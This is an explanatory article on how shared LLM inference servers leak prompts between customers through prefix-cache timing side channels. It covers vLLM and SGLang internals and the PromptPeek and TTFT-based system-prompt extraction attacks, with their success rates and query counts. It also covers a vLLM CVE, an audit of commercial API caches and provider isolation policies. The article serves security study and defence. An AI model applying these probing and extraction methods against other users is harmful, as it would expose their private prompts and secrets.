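# Why shared AI inference platforms leak between customers through side channels that single-tenant deployments avoid

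## How a shared inference server works and where a side channel comes from

An AI inference platform runs a trained model for customers, who send it text and get the model's answers back. Most platforms serve many customers from the same machines because the processors that run large models are expensive and sit idle if too few people use them. Work for one customer changes the machine's state, and another customer can sometimes detect the change, most often because a reply arrives sooner than it otherwise would. This creates a side channel, an unintended way to infer secret data from timing, load or another side effect of processing that data. Side channels differ from direct exposure, in which a fault gives one customer's data directly to another.

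Whether a platform has such a channel depends on who trusts whom and on who shares which parts of the system. These are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires understanding something of what a server does between receiving a prompt and sending back the first word.

### From prompt to first token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A serving engine is the software that feeds requests to the model and collects its output. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, grew out of a 2023 paper by Kwon, Li and colleagues, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through the engine's code as of August 2025.

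The engine turns the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. A scheduler then works in short steps. In each step it first makes room for requests that are already producing answers, then admits new ones from the queue, by order of arrival or by priority, until the step is full. All the chosen requests pass through the model together as a batch. Batching saves work because every pass has to load the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). A single pass that serves thirty requests loads them once instead of thirty times.

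A newly admitted request first goes through prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the limit is usually how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each requiring another pass through the model. A decode pass involves little arithmetic per request but still has to load all the weights, so the limit is memory speed.

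Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. It consists mostly of queueing and prefill (Yan and Zhang, 2026, *Mirage*), while the gaps between later tokens reflect decode. A customer who receives streamed answers can measure both the TTFT and these gaps with an ordinary computer's clock.

Decode would be very slow if the model had to reprocess all the earlier tokens at each step. Each attention layer, which relates tokens to one another, computes three lists of numbers for token $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to $i$, turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$, and outputs the weighted average $o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. To generate token 1,001, the model needs the keys and values of the previous 1,000 tokens. These never change, because later tokens don't affect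 earlier ones, so the engine stores them in what is called the KV cache.

The KV cache takes up a lot of memory. For OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues calculated that each token needs 800 KB, because each of the 40 layers stores a key and a value of 5,120 numbers each, at two bytes per number. A text of 2,048 tokens fills about 1.6 GB. On a GPU with 40 GB, the model's weights took roughly 65% of the memory and the KV cache close to 30%, so the space for the cache limits how many customers a machine can serve at once. To ease this limit, they split the cache into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory. In today's vLLM, each block holds 16 tokens by default, and several requests can share a block.

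### Reuse across requests

Many prompts begin with the same text. An application puts the same instructions before every question, users ask several questions about one long document, and a chat program resends the whole conversation with each new message. The model computes the same keys and values for the same opening tokens, so an engine can avoid repeating that work by keeping the KV cache of earlier requests. It can reuse the cache only for the beginning of a prompt, because a token's keys and values depend on every token before it. This is why it is called a prefix cache. A cache hit occurs when a prompt's opening is in the cache, and a miss occurs when the model has to compute it. A hit shortens prefill but not decode, so its effect is visible in TTFT.

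The stored blocks outlast the request that created them. Gordic explains that when a request ends, vLLM returns its blocks to the free pool with their labels attached, and any later request with the same opening can reuse them. vLLM evicts them only when it needs the space, starting with those unused longest. It enables prefix caching by default.

To find a stored block the engine needs a label for it, and the way it makes the label decides who can share. A hash function $H$ turns any input into a short fingerprint, the same for equal inputs and practically never the same for different ones. With a block size of $B$ tokens, Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the labels as a chain:

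$$h_0 = H(\text{first } B \text{ tokens}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ \text{next } B \text{ tokens}).$$

Because each fingerprint goes into the next, $h_j$ represents the whole text up to the end of block $j$. The engine looks up $h_0$, then $h_1$, and so on until a fingerprint is not in the cache. It stores only full blocks. The engine's design document, vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, gives an example with four-token blocks in which the first ten tokens of a 14-token prompt match an earlier request. The engine reuses eight of those tokens, but the model computes the third block again because only two of its four tokens match. The amount reused therefore depends on where the prompts first differ. With 16-token blocks, a prompt that first differs from a stored text at token 1,990 reuses 124 blocks, while one that first differs at token 5 reuses none.

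The chain contains only the text, with no account number or customer name. Two strangers who send the same opening therefore produce the same labels and reach the same blocks, unless someone has set the optional cache salt, an extra input to the hash that keeps them apart. The stored numbers are correct for both strangers, and neither receives anything that belongs to the other, but the second can learn that somebody has sent this text before.

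Operators have a reason to reuse cached prefixes across customers. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of real prompt collections in which 9 to 60% of requests share a prefix with another request from the same user, and reuse across different users reaches 30%. An operator who separates customers keeps the reuse within each customer's requests but loses the reuse between customers.

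### Tenants, trust domains and machines

A tenant is a customer, team or application whose requests a platform serves and accounts for separately. A trust domain is a set of users and programs that can see one another's data without harm. A company that runs twelve applications on separate budgets has twelve tenants, but only one trust domain if the same staff may see all the data.

Neither fact determines who shares infrastructure, meaning the processors, the memory and the running copies of the model. An engineering firm might rent eight GPUs in a cloud company's data centre and run its own copy of a model on them. Only its own engineers send requests, and all of them may read one another's files. The firm owns none of the hardware, and strangers rent the machines in the next rack, but everyone who uses the firm's model servers belongs to a single trust domain.

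A bank might run a model on its own server for both its merger advisers and its traders, who must not find out which companies the advisers are working on. No outsider has access to the server, but the same running model still processes prompts from two trust domains that would do each other real harm.

The bank has a multi-tenant deployment, where two or more trust domains use the same running model servers. The engineering firm has a single-tenant deployment, where every request to the model servers comes from one trust domain. The term "single-tenant" is slightly misleading, since the company with twelve applications also has a single-tenant deployment if no one else uses its servers.

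Established cloud vocabulary sorts these cases differently. ISO/IEC (2023), the international standards bodies, define a private cloud as one that a single customer uses exclusively and also controls. That definition fits the bank's server, which has the problem, but fits the firm's rented machines poorly. Their definition of multi-tenancy requires that tenants and their data be "isolated from and inaccessible to one another", which assumes the isolation that is in doubt here. According to the documentation of Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, "hard" multi-tenancy implies strong isolation, but people often use the term for tenants who do not trust each other, so it can refer to either separation or distrust.

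### Three conditions for a leak

A side channel between tenants needs three things at once:

1. The tenants share some state, such as a cache or a queue.
2. The victim's secret changes that state.
3. Someone in another trust domain can observe the change.

Suppose an adviser at the bank enters the name of a takeover target into a standard letter-writing prompt. Everyone on the server shares the cache, which meets the first condition. The prompt leaves cached blocks with labels that depend on the company's name, which meets the second. A trader who knows the standard prompt fills in a guess, sends it, and times the reply. If the reply comes early, the adviser has probably written about that company.

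The trader needs no special access. Yan and Zhang assume the attacker is an ordinary customer who can open several accounts, send any prompt and time the answers, but cannot read other people's prompts or the server's memory. The trader never sees the adviser's text. A hit only confirms a guess, which must match a whole block and everything before it. That is easy when the guess is a name from a short list of plausible companies, but an adviser's free-form prose would be much harder to guess.

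Removing any one of the conditions closes the channel. The bank could split the cache, keep sensitive prompts out of it, or give the advisers their own server. The last option is the single-tenant solution, and it removes only the third condition. The new server runs the same engine with prefix caching on, so the advisers still share a cache, their prompts still leave the same blocks in it, and a repeated prompt still gets a faster answer. But the trader can no longer send requests to the machine and so has no replies to time. One adviser could still detect another's prompt, but this does no harm by the definition of a trust domain.

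That last step depends on drawing the trust domain correctly. Two teams of advisers working for rival bidders form two trust domains, so the third condition holds again even on the advisers' own server. Single tenancy also protects only against co-tenants, and somebody who watches the encrypted network traffic may still learn something from it.

All three conditions held in ordinary clouds before anyone sold access to language models. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, several of which run on one physical server. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) tested whether an attacker could get onto the same server as a chosen victim on Amazon's EC2 service. They launched 20 virtual machines soon after the victim's started, for a few dollars, and 40% of the time at least one landed on the victim's server. They then filled the processor's cache with their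 own data, waited, and timed how long it took to read the data again. A slow reading meant that a neighbour had been busy. On EC2 this revealed whether two virtual machines shared a server and roughly how much traffic a neighbouring website received. On their own test machine, built to resemble Amazon's, the same method detected a neighbour's keystrokes and missed only 5%. They did not recover cryptographic keys, which they judged harder. They assumed the provider was trustworthy and considered only attacks by its other customers. They called physical machines that hold only one customer's virtual machines "the only foolproof solution". In 2014 Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published a finer technique, Flush+Reload, which exploits a cache that several processor cores share. In 2017 researchers discovered Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let an attacker read other programs' memory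 through a cache side channel.

### Telling a hit from a miss

Addagada measured the timing difference on an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, using vLLM to run Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the TTFT was 149.6 milliseconds when the model had to compute the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. The difference of 116.8 milliseconds is the time the engine saved by skipping the prefill work.

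Such measurements easily go wrong, because a request meant to miss the cache may hit an entry left over from an earlier trial. To prevent this, Addagada gave every uncached request a unique opening and checked the server's counters, which showed a hit rate of 0.7% in that group. Each condition had two rounds of fifty requests. The effect also appeared in a second setup that shared no code with the first, so it isn't specific to vLLM or NVIDIA hardware. That setup ran a 3-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp on an Apple M4, and the times for a 781-token prefix were 1,861 milliseconds uncached and 173 cached.

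With a 1,447-token prefix on the A100, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds, a difference of 65.4 milliseconds. Shorter prefixes save less time.

All the A100 times come from the server's own counters and exclude network delay. An attacker across the internet sees the same gap with a varying delay added, and the standard remedy is to average several replies. Suppose the added delay has a known average and a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and is roughly normally distributed. The attacker subtracts the average delay and sets a threshold halfway between the two times, at 91.2 milliseconds. A single reply falls on the wrong side about 12% of the time. The mean of $n$ independent replies has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$ milliseconds, so the mean of four is wrong about 1% of the time and the mean of nine about 0.02% of the time. The number of replies needed grows with the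 square of the ratio of noise to gap.

The number of replies an attacker needs grows with the inverse square of the timing gap, so a small gap is much harder to detect. Spread over the 132 full blocks of the prefix, the 116.8-millisecond gap is about 0.9 milliseconds per block. An attacker who knows everything but the last block would need roughly 70,000 replies to test a guess at the same noise level with a 1% error rate, or about 700 if the noise were ten times smaller. The attack is easier if the secret comes early in the prompt and is followed by a long stretch of text the attacker knows. A right guess then lets the server reuse the cache for all of that text, while a wrong guess prevents it from reusing any, so the gap is large again.

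A probe goes through prefill like any other request and leaves its own blocks in the cache, so a second identical probe hits whether or not the victim sent the same text. The attacker can practise on harmless text as often as needed to learn what hits and misses look like. But to test the victim's text again, the attacker has to evict the old blocks, for instance by flooding the server with unrelated requests, and that evicts the victim's blocks too. An application's standing instructions return to the cache with the next user's request, so the attacker can test them again. A letter that the adviser sends once allows only one clean reading per guess, so the attacker can't average several readings.

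Server conditions affect the attack about as much as the attacker's patience does. Pennas and colleagues compared the TTFT distributions of cache hits and misses across several models by measuring the area they share, which is zero when the distributions are completely separate and one when they are identical. Longer prefixes and larger models reduced the overlap. Faster GPUs increased it because a miss adds less delay on them, and on a model with half a billion parameters the difference between hits and misses was negligible. Load had the largest effect. As requests per second rose, queueing and batching dominated the delay, and at high rates hits and misses were nearly indistinguishable on every model tested.

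They conclude that heavy load effectively eliminates the leak. That seems right for single replies, which the overlap describes. But two distributions can overlap almost entirely and still have slightly different averages. If the target text keeps coming back, an attacker can keep collecting replies to detect that difference, or wait until the server is quiet.

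## Two serving engines with one cache for all users

Researchers first demonstrated this leak on open-source serving engines. By default, these engines keep one prefix cache for all users. In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues recovered other users' prompts from the order in which a server answered requests. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used the time to first token instead. Both groups attacked SGLang, a widely used alternative to vLLM. Song and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang's developers in September 2024 and learned that another group had reported it the same week.

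SGLang was the better target because its cache can match a new prompt to an old one token by token, while vLLM's cache matches only whole blocks of tokens.

### Matching by token or by block

SGLang keeps its cache in a radix tree, where texts with the same opening share a path until they first differ. If the bank's advisers have written "Draft a letter to the board of Harlow Foods" and "Draft a letter to the board of Harlow Steel", the tree stores the text through "Harlow" once and then branches. When a new prompt arrives, the engine follows the tree from the root until no branch matches the next token, and reuses the cache up to that point. vLLM looks up chained fingerprints of full blocks, so it reuses a block only if every token in it matches.

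This difference can greatly affect how many guesses an attacker needs. On SGLang, each additional correct token in a guess saves the server a little more work, which the attacker may be able to detect. On vLLM with 16-token blocks, a guess with 15 correct tokens and one wrong one saves no more work than a guess that is entirely wrong. Similarly, a thief opening a combination lock with four ten-digit wheels needs at most 40 tries if each wheel clicks at the right digit, but up to 10,000 if the wheels don't click.

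For a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a text of $L$ tokens and blocks of $B$ tokens, the largest number of guesses an attacker could need is

$$N_{\text{token}} = L\,V \qquad \text{or} \qquad N_{\text{block}} = \frac{L}{B}\,V^{B}.$$

Addagada uses a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. Guessing sixteen tokens one at a time then takes at most 2.4 million guesses, while guessing all sixteen at once could take about $10^{83}$. In practice, the attacks needed far fewer than 2.4 million, because an attacker can use a language model to try the most likely next tokens first.

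Fingerprints carry a separate risk. If two different texts had the same fingerprint, known as a collision, the engine would use one customer's stored numbers for another customer's request, exposing the data directly. Early versions of vLLM did not rule this out. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, a cryptographic hash with no known collisions. Operators can still choose a faster, non-cryptographic hash, but the documentation warns that a collision could leak private information between tenants.

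### Reading the order of replies

Wu and colleagues call their attack PromptPeek. They assume the attacker has an ordinary account and no control over the server. The attacker knows how the engine schedules requests and evicts old cache entries because the code is public. The attacker also has the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies publish their tokenizers even for closed models because they bill by the token.

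At the time, SGLang served waiting requests in order of longest prefix match with its cache, so that it could reuse cached prefixes before it had to evict them. A request that matched even one more token than another went ahead of it in the queue.

Suppose an attacker has recovered the start of another user's prompt. The attacker uses a local language model to predict likely next tokens, then sends guesses ending in those tokens, along with filler requests whose match length is known. A correct guess matches as many cached tokens as the filler requests do, so its reply arrives among theirs, while wrong guesses match one token fewer and their replies arrive later. The attacker adds the correct token to the recovered text and repeats the process for the next one.

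This makes a tiny difference easy to see. Reusing one token saves the GPU a fraction of a millisecond, but losing a place in the queue can mean waiting for one or more whole batches. The attacker only needs to notice which reply came first. (Addagada describes PromptPeek as comparing timing patterns across a list of candidate prompts. The original attack uses no such list and can recover prompts the attacker has never seen.)

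Wu and colleagues ran SGLang on one A100 with 80 GB of memory, serving Llama2-13B, and tested three levels of attacker knowledge. In the first, the attacker knew nothing about the prompt. In the second, the attacker used the same application as the victim, so they knew the template and only needed to recover what the victim had typed into it. In the third, the attacker knew the user's input and the model's answer and tried to recover the template, which some companies sell or keep secret. The table shows how many prompts were recovered in full, with the average number of guesses per prompt in brackets.

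| What the attacker knew | Fill-in templates (180 prompts) | Role prompts (153 prompts) | Instructions (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 (4,843) | 120 (1,502) | 899 (2,183) |
| The template | 170 (3,115) | 151 (1,234) | 997 (948) |
| The input and the answer | 102 (4,641) | 150 (1,687) | 995 (1,298) |

Their headline success rates are 95%, 99% and 98% for the three levels, but these include partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, the attacker recovered 81% of all the prompts in full, but only 31% of the fill-in templates. For the fill-in templates at the third level, the published counts of full, partial and failed recoveries add up to 190, so at least one count is slightly off. The fill-in templates came from PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, and contained typos, emojis and odd formatting that the attacker's model predicted badly. The other two collections are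 tidier, and many of the role prompts begin with the same few words. Real users' prompts are probably closer to the PromptBase ones in this respect.

Knowing the template helps an attacker most when the unknown part is short. One template asked the model to calculate a user's body mass index and plan exercise and meals, with blanks for gender, age, weight and height. The attack recovered "male", "35", "90kg" and "5 feet 9 inches" in 60 requests. Partial recovery can also do harm. The attack recovered only the first blanks in a long budgeting prompt, but these revealed the user's monthly income of $4,000 and spending on housing, food, transport and insurance.

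Wu and colleagues left filler requests out of their counts, so a server would see more traffic than they report. On a server that runs batches of 16, each round of guesses needs more than 30 filler requests, and each round in these tests contained a single guess. If the count of 60 requests also excludes filler, the attacker sent about 2,000 in all. This still takes little compute, since each request generates only one token of output, but an operator who watches for unusual traffic would be more likely to notice 2,000 requests than 60.

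The number of guesses also varied widely around these averages. When the attacker knew the template or the input, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few rare ones took hundreds or thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. One prompt contained a sentence in Turkish, and the attack had not found its first token after 1,200 requests. The attack has to stop at a token it cannot guess, because guessing the later tokens depends on knowing that one. A rare word early in a prompt therefore protects the rest of the text, at least from an attacker who does not expect it.

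### Reading the clock

Song and colleagues targeted system prompts, the standing instructions that an application puts before every user's message. Developers often treat these as trade secrets. They built a chatbot on SGLang 0.3.0 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then attacked it as a user connecting over a local network.

The chatbot accepted two kinds of request, one where it put the system prompt before the user's message and one where it passed the user's text to the engine unchanged. The attacker needs the first kind to get the system prompt into the cache and the second to submit a guess that starts from the first token. A user who can only add messages after the system prompt cannot test guesses about it, because everything that user sends already begins with the right text.

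A dedicated server would not protect this chatbot, because the attacker is one of its own users. Even if a single company rents the whole machine, the server handles requests from at least two trust domains. Blocking direct access to the engine would protect the system prompt, but users could still probe one another's messages because those all follow the same opening.

The timing signal from a single token is very small. Song and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 takes about 0.045 milliseconds to process one token and less than 0.001 milliseconds to load it from the cache. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which they ran in compressed form, loading a token from the cache saves about 0.45 milliseconds.

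To detect a hit, they compared each guess with a control, a prompt with the same known opening and a last token that was almost certainly wrong. They sent the two close together, so that a passing slowdown would affect both, and classified the guess as a hit if the difference between the two times crossed a threshold. In a test with 4,000 hits and 4,000 misses, a single comparison caught 88% of the hits and mistook 10% of the misses for hits. They then made ten comparisons per guess and counted it as a hit only if more than five crossed the threshold, which caught 99% of the hits and mislabelled 0.3% of the misses.

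The improvement is large, but it would be larger if the errors were independent. Ten independent comparisons would mislabel only about 0.015% of the misses, a twentieth of the measured rate. Some disturbances evidently lasted through several comparisons, which limits how much repetition can help over a short period.

The search for the text works much as in PromptPeek. A language model proposes the next token, the timing test accepts or rejects it, and the model becomes less likely to propose a rejected token again. Song and colleagues trained the model on a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts, after setting aside 200 of them as victims. The attacker gave up on a position after 80 guesses.

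The attack recovered tokens with 89.0% accuracy and a 4% false-positive rate, and needed 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries per recovered token. Each guess takes twenty queries, ten for the guess and ten for the control.

These figures describe individual tokens, and the attack rarely recovered a whole prompt. In the more successful half of the 200 cases, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens. The best result was 81 tokens, most of the instructions for a travel-planning assistant, after 513 guesses and 10,260 queries. The attack usually stopped because the attacker's model failed to propose the right token, not because the timing test was too inaccurate. Song and colleagues started from a small model and trained it for a few hours on one GPU, so a better predictor would get further. But their training data came from the same collection as the victims' prompts, and a real attacker might not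 have such a close match.

### How much longer blocks help

Both groups suggested making the server ignore very short matches. Song and colleagues simulated a server that shares cached text only in units of at least $K$ tokens, so the attacker has to guess $K$ tokens at once. The recovery rate fell from 91.5% at $K=1$ to 81.0% at $K=2$, 67.5% at $K=3$ and 49.0% at $K=4$. The average number of queries per token, including tokens the attack failed to recover, rose from 215 to 471.

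Going from one token to four roughly doubled the attacker's effort, although it multiplied the number of possible guesses by more than $10^{15}$. Almost all of those guesses are gibberish that an attacker with a language model would never try. For the same reason, the figure of $10^{83}$ possible guesses for a 16-token block overstates the protection that blocks of that size give.

A better measure is how predictable the text is. If the attacker's model gives the right block a probability of $p$, at most $1/p$ blocks can be at least that likely, so an attacker who starts with the most likely block and works down will reach the right one within $1/p$ guesses. If each of sixteen tokens has a probability of one half given the tokens before it, then $p = 2^{-16}$ and the attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses. A stock legal phrase could be that predictable. If the typical probability is one in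 ten, the limit becomes $10^{16}$, which is too many for an attacker who has to send a request for every guess. Ordinary prose has enough unpredictable words that reconstructing it in 16-token blocks is infeasible in practice. As Addagada points out, this argument fails when the attacker knows the template and only a short field is missing.

vLLM has moved steadily towards longer blocks. vLLM 0.11.2 still listed one token among the permitted block sizes, while version 0.26.0, which Addagada tested in 2026, rejects that setting with an error. The default was 16 tokens in vLLM 0.23.0 and, by Addagada's account, in 0.26.0 as well. By November 2026, the documentation of vLLM gave a default of 64. At that length even the stock phrase, with a probability of one half per token, could take up to $2^{64}$ guesses, or about $10^{19}$. A newer setting lets operators match prefixes at a finer interval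 than the block size, however, so the block size alone no longer shows how much an attacker has to guess at once.

SGLang still uses fine-grained matching. In July 2026, its documentation listed a default page size (its term for block size) of one token. The default varies by hardware and is 128 tokens on Huawei's Ascend chips.

SGLang now serves requests in order of arrival by default. A longer match doesn't move a request up the queue, so PromptPeek loses its signal unless the operator switches longest prefix match back on. The timing signal that Song and colleagues used remains, because the engine still reuses cached tokens and answers sooner when it does. SGLang also has an option, off by default, to report in each reply how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache. If the operator of a shared server turned it on, an attacker could read the exact length of the match without timing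 anything.

### The vLLM advisory

In May 2025 the vLLM project published a security advisory, CVE-2025-46570, about prefix-cache timing. *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, its entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes the tests behind it. The testers ran a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in vLLM 0.5.1 with a block size of two tokens, far below the default.

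A score called AUC measured how well response times separated cache hits from misses. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hit looks more like a hit than a randomly chosen miss does, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was 0.99 with a shared prefix of eight tokens and 0.571 with one token. The advisory treats the one-token result as reasonable evidence of a leak, which seems generous. A one-token match does not fill a two-token block, so the engine should reuse nothing and the score should be close to 0.5.

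MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 2.6 out of 10, or "low". The score is based on an attack that is complex, needs an account on the system and some action by a user, and reveals only limited information. That describes an attempt to rebuild free text from long blocks fairly well, but it fits less well when the attacker wants to confirm one name in a standard letter, because a single yes or no may then reveal the whole secret.

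Upgrading alone does not solve the problem, although the database lists the affected versions as those before 0.9.0. The fix, contributed by dr75 (2025), added an optional cache-salt field to requests. If nobody fills in that field, all customers of the server still share one cache. Addagada measured the timing gap on version 0.26.0, which came long after the fix.

### Noise, eviction and other people's traffic

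Measurements support the common objection that such small differences would disappear on a busy production server, but only for some attacks.

Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek with up to 1,000 simulated users, each sending 40 requests every three hours. With up to 200 users, who together sent somewhat less than one request per second, the attack recovered nearly the entire prompt each time. With more users, the recovered text became much shorter because the server filled its memory with new prompts and evicted the victim's before the attacker had finished. Reducing the usable memory had the same effect, and with 200 users the attack became less effective when the GPU had less than 70 GB. The attacker's own requests also take up memory, so an attacker who sends unnecessary requests can evict the prompt they are trying to recover.

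One request per second is light traffic for a commercial service, so a busy server with a small cache would have given some protection against this attack. But engines are getting better at keeping prompts for longer, which gives an attacker more time. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama3-8B, which stores much less data per token, and recovered all 153 role prompts in full without any background knowledge, compared with 120 on the older model. Operators of vLLM can also move cached text from the GPU to ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper.

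Eviction gives little protection to a popular application's system prompt, because each new user brings it back into the cache. Wu and colleagues left this case out of their analysis, so their results under load probably understate the risk to system prompts. Song and colleagues even used eviction to clear the traces of their earlier guesses. They sent a short burst of unrelated requests, which emptied the cache in all 10,000 trials.

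Network noise is a bigger obstacle to the timing attack. Song and colleagues assumed a stable local connection, and most of the noise they had to average out came from the GPU. If delays across the internet have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, an attacker would need roughly 270,000 replies for each guess to detect a saving of 0.45 milliseconds with a 1% error rate. Recovering a prompt token by token from timing alone is therefore realistic only for someone close to the server, such as a colleague on the company network. PromptPeek avoided this problem because the queue magnified the timing difference, but under SGLang's current default the queue no longer does so.

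Checking from far away whether somebody else has submitted a known long document is much easier, and a few replies can be enough.

Both groups that attacked SGLang ran a single server, so the attacker's guesses always reached the cache that held the victim's prompt. A large service spreads requests over many servers, and a correct guess will miss if it reaches a server that doesn't hold the victim's prompt. Wu and colleagues name this as the main difference between their experiments and a public cloud, and leave it for later work.

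## Managed APIs and the scope of their prompt caches

A customer who runs vLLM or SGLang can check the settings to see who shares the cache, but customers of a managed API can't see the engine's settings or how many servers the provider uses. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect a shared cache from outside and tested it on 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts among all their customers.

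### How the audit works

The researchers used their own accounts as both victim and attacker, so they never probed anyone else's prompts. To try to produce a cache hit, the victim account sends a long random prompt, then the attacker account sends the same prompt and measures the time to the first token. A provider may spread requests over many servers, so the victim account can send the prompt several times to get it into more of the servers' caches. To produce a miss, the attacker account sends a random prompt that nobody has sent before. Each measurement needs a new prompt because each probe leaves its own copy in the cache.

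Both procedures end the same way, with the attacker account timing a random prompt of the same length. If the provider has no cache, the two sets of times come from the same distribution, however noisy the network or busy the servers. This is the null hypothesis, which Gu and colleagues tested with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of replies in the first procedure that arrive within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the share in the second. The test looks for the largest gap between them,

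$$D = \max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\bigr].$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed gap $D$ if the provider has no cache. With $n$ timings from each procedure, it is roughly $e^{-nD^2}$. For 250 timings each, a gap of 0.27 gives a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. The attacker doesn't need a cache hit on every attempt. If only half the attempts reach a server that holds the prompt, and hits are clearly faster than misses, the gap is about 0.5 and the p-value is far smaller.

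If an auditor reports caching only when the p-value is below a threshold, the chance of wrongly reporting a cache at a provider without one is at most that threshold. A 5% threshold, common in many sciences, would produce about one false alarm on average across 17 providers without caches, so an audit like this needs a much stricter threshold.

The p-value does not limit the rate of false negatives. The test can miss a provider's cache if the time saved is too small or the attacker's requests reach the wrong servers. It missed the cache at DeepSeek, a Chinese provider whose replies reported that tokens had come from the cache, though Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in timing. Other providers among the nine without detected caching may therefore also have had a cache.

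To find out who shares a cache, the researchers changed which accounts played victim and attacker:

| Victim and attacker | One cache per user | One cache per organisation | One cache for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same user | Hits | Hits | Hits |
| Two users in one organisation | Misses | Hits | Hits |
| Users in two organisations | Misses | Misses | Hits |

Cache hits between two organisations are strong evidence that unrelated customers share a cache, but misses are weaker evidence that they don't, because the test can fail to detect a shared cache for the same reasons it can fail to detect any cache.

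At OpenAI, the globally shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that search systems use to compare meanings. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching for its chat models in October 2024, it said that organisations did not share caches. That statement was about the chat models, so it can be true even though the embedding model's cache was shared. A customer who sends confidential documents to an embedding model also needs to know who shares that model's cache.

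The audit showed that at seven providers, a stranger who guessed a long enough piece of text could in principle find out whether another customer had recently sent it. Gu and colleagues did not recover any customer's prompt. They reported their findings to the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, including ending cache sharing between organisations and updating their documentation.

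### What timing revealed about a model's design

Cache timing revealed part of the architecture of OpenAI's embedding model, which OpenAI had not disclosed. When the researchers sent prompts with the same beginning but different endings, the model responded faster if that beginning had been sent before.

In a decoder-only model, the design of most chatbots, the stored keys and values for the beginning of a text stay valid whatever follows it. In an encoder, a common design for embedding models, each token's keys and values depend on the tokens on both sides, so changing the end of a text also changes those of the beginning, and the stored ones can't be reused. The faster replies were therefore evidence that the embedding model is decoder-only.

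This leak exposes the provider's own secret, which a customer can find with a single account. Moving each customer to a dedicated server would not hide the secret, since customers could run the same test there.

### The boundaries providers document

All five large providers now say that customers do not share prompt caches, but they separate the caches by different units. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their policies in their prompt caching guides, Anthropic in *Prompt caching*, Google Cloud in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, and AWS in *Amazon Bedrock prompt caching*.

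| Service | Who can share a cache | Can a customer avoid caching? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Users in one organisation, within one processing region | Yes, on GPT-5.6 and later |
| Claude API | Users in one workspace | Yes, except in Managed Agents |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Users in one project | Yes, for a whole project |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users in one account | Depends on the model |
| Azure OpenAI | Users in one subscription | No |

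An organisation is usually a whole company. Projects, workspaces and subscriptions are smaller units a company can create to separate teams, applications or budgets. These units protect a customer better only if the customer uses them. Anthropic's *Workspaces* says that every organisation starts with one default workspace and that each API key, the credential a program uses to send requests, belongs to a single workspace. A company that never creates another workspace has one cache for all its staff and applications.

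The cache boundary for the same model can also depend on where a customer buys it. Anthropic isolates caches by workspace on its own API, on its Claude Platform on AWS and on Microsoft Foundry, but by organisation on Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages. Google Cloud, however, describes Claude caches as unique to a project, which is narrower. Either boundary separates unrelated customers, but the difference matters to a company that uses separate projects to keep two teams from learning about each other's work. Until Anthropic's and Google's descriptions agree, such a company is safer assuming that its projects share a cache, or testing whether they do.

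Azure's statement has a smaller ambiguity. Microsoft says that subscriptions do not share prompt caches, but it says so in a description of caches that stay in memory for up to an hour. Models newer than GPT-5.4 no longer offer in-memory caching and keep their caches for up to 24 hours. The wording is general enough to cover both types, and nothing suggests that the longer-lived caches work differently, but a customer with strict requirements would want written confirmation that subscriptions do not share those either.

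### Whom a boundary protects

These promises protect each of the provider's direct customers from the others. If everyone in a customer's organisation belongs to one trust domain, the boundary protects it from prefix-cache attacks about as well as a dedicated server would, even though other customers' requests still run on the same machines. Side channels that do not depend on the cache, such as delays caused by another customer's load, remain.

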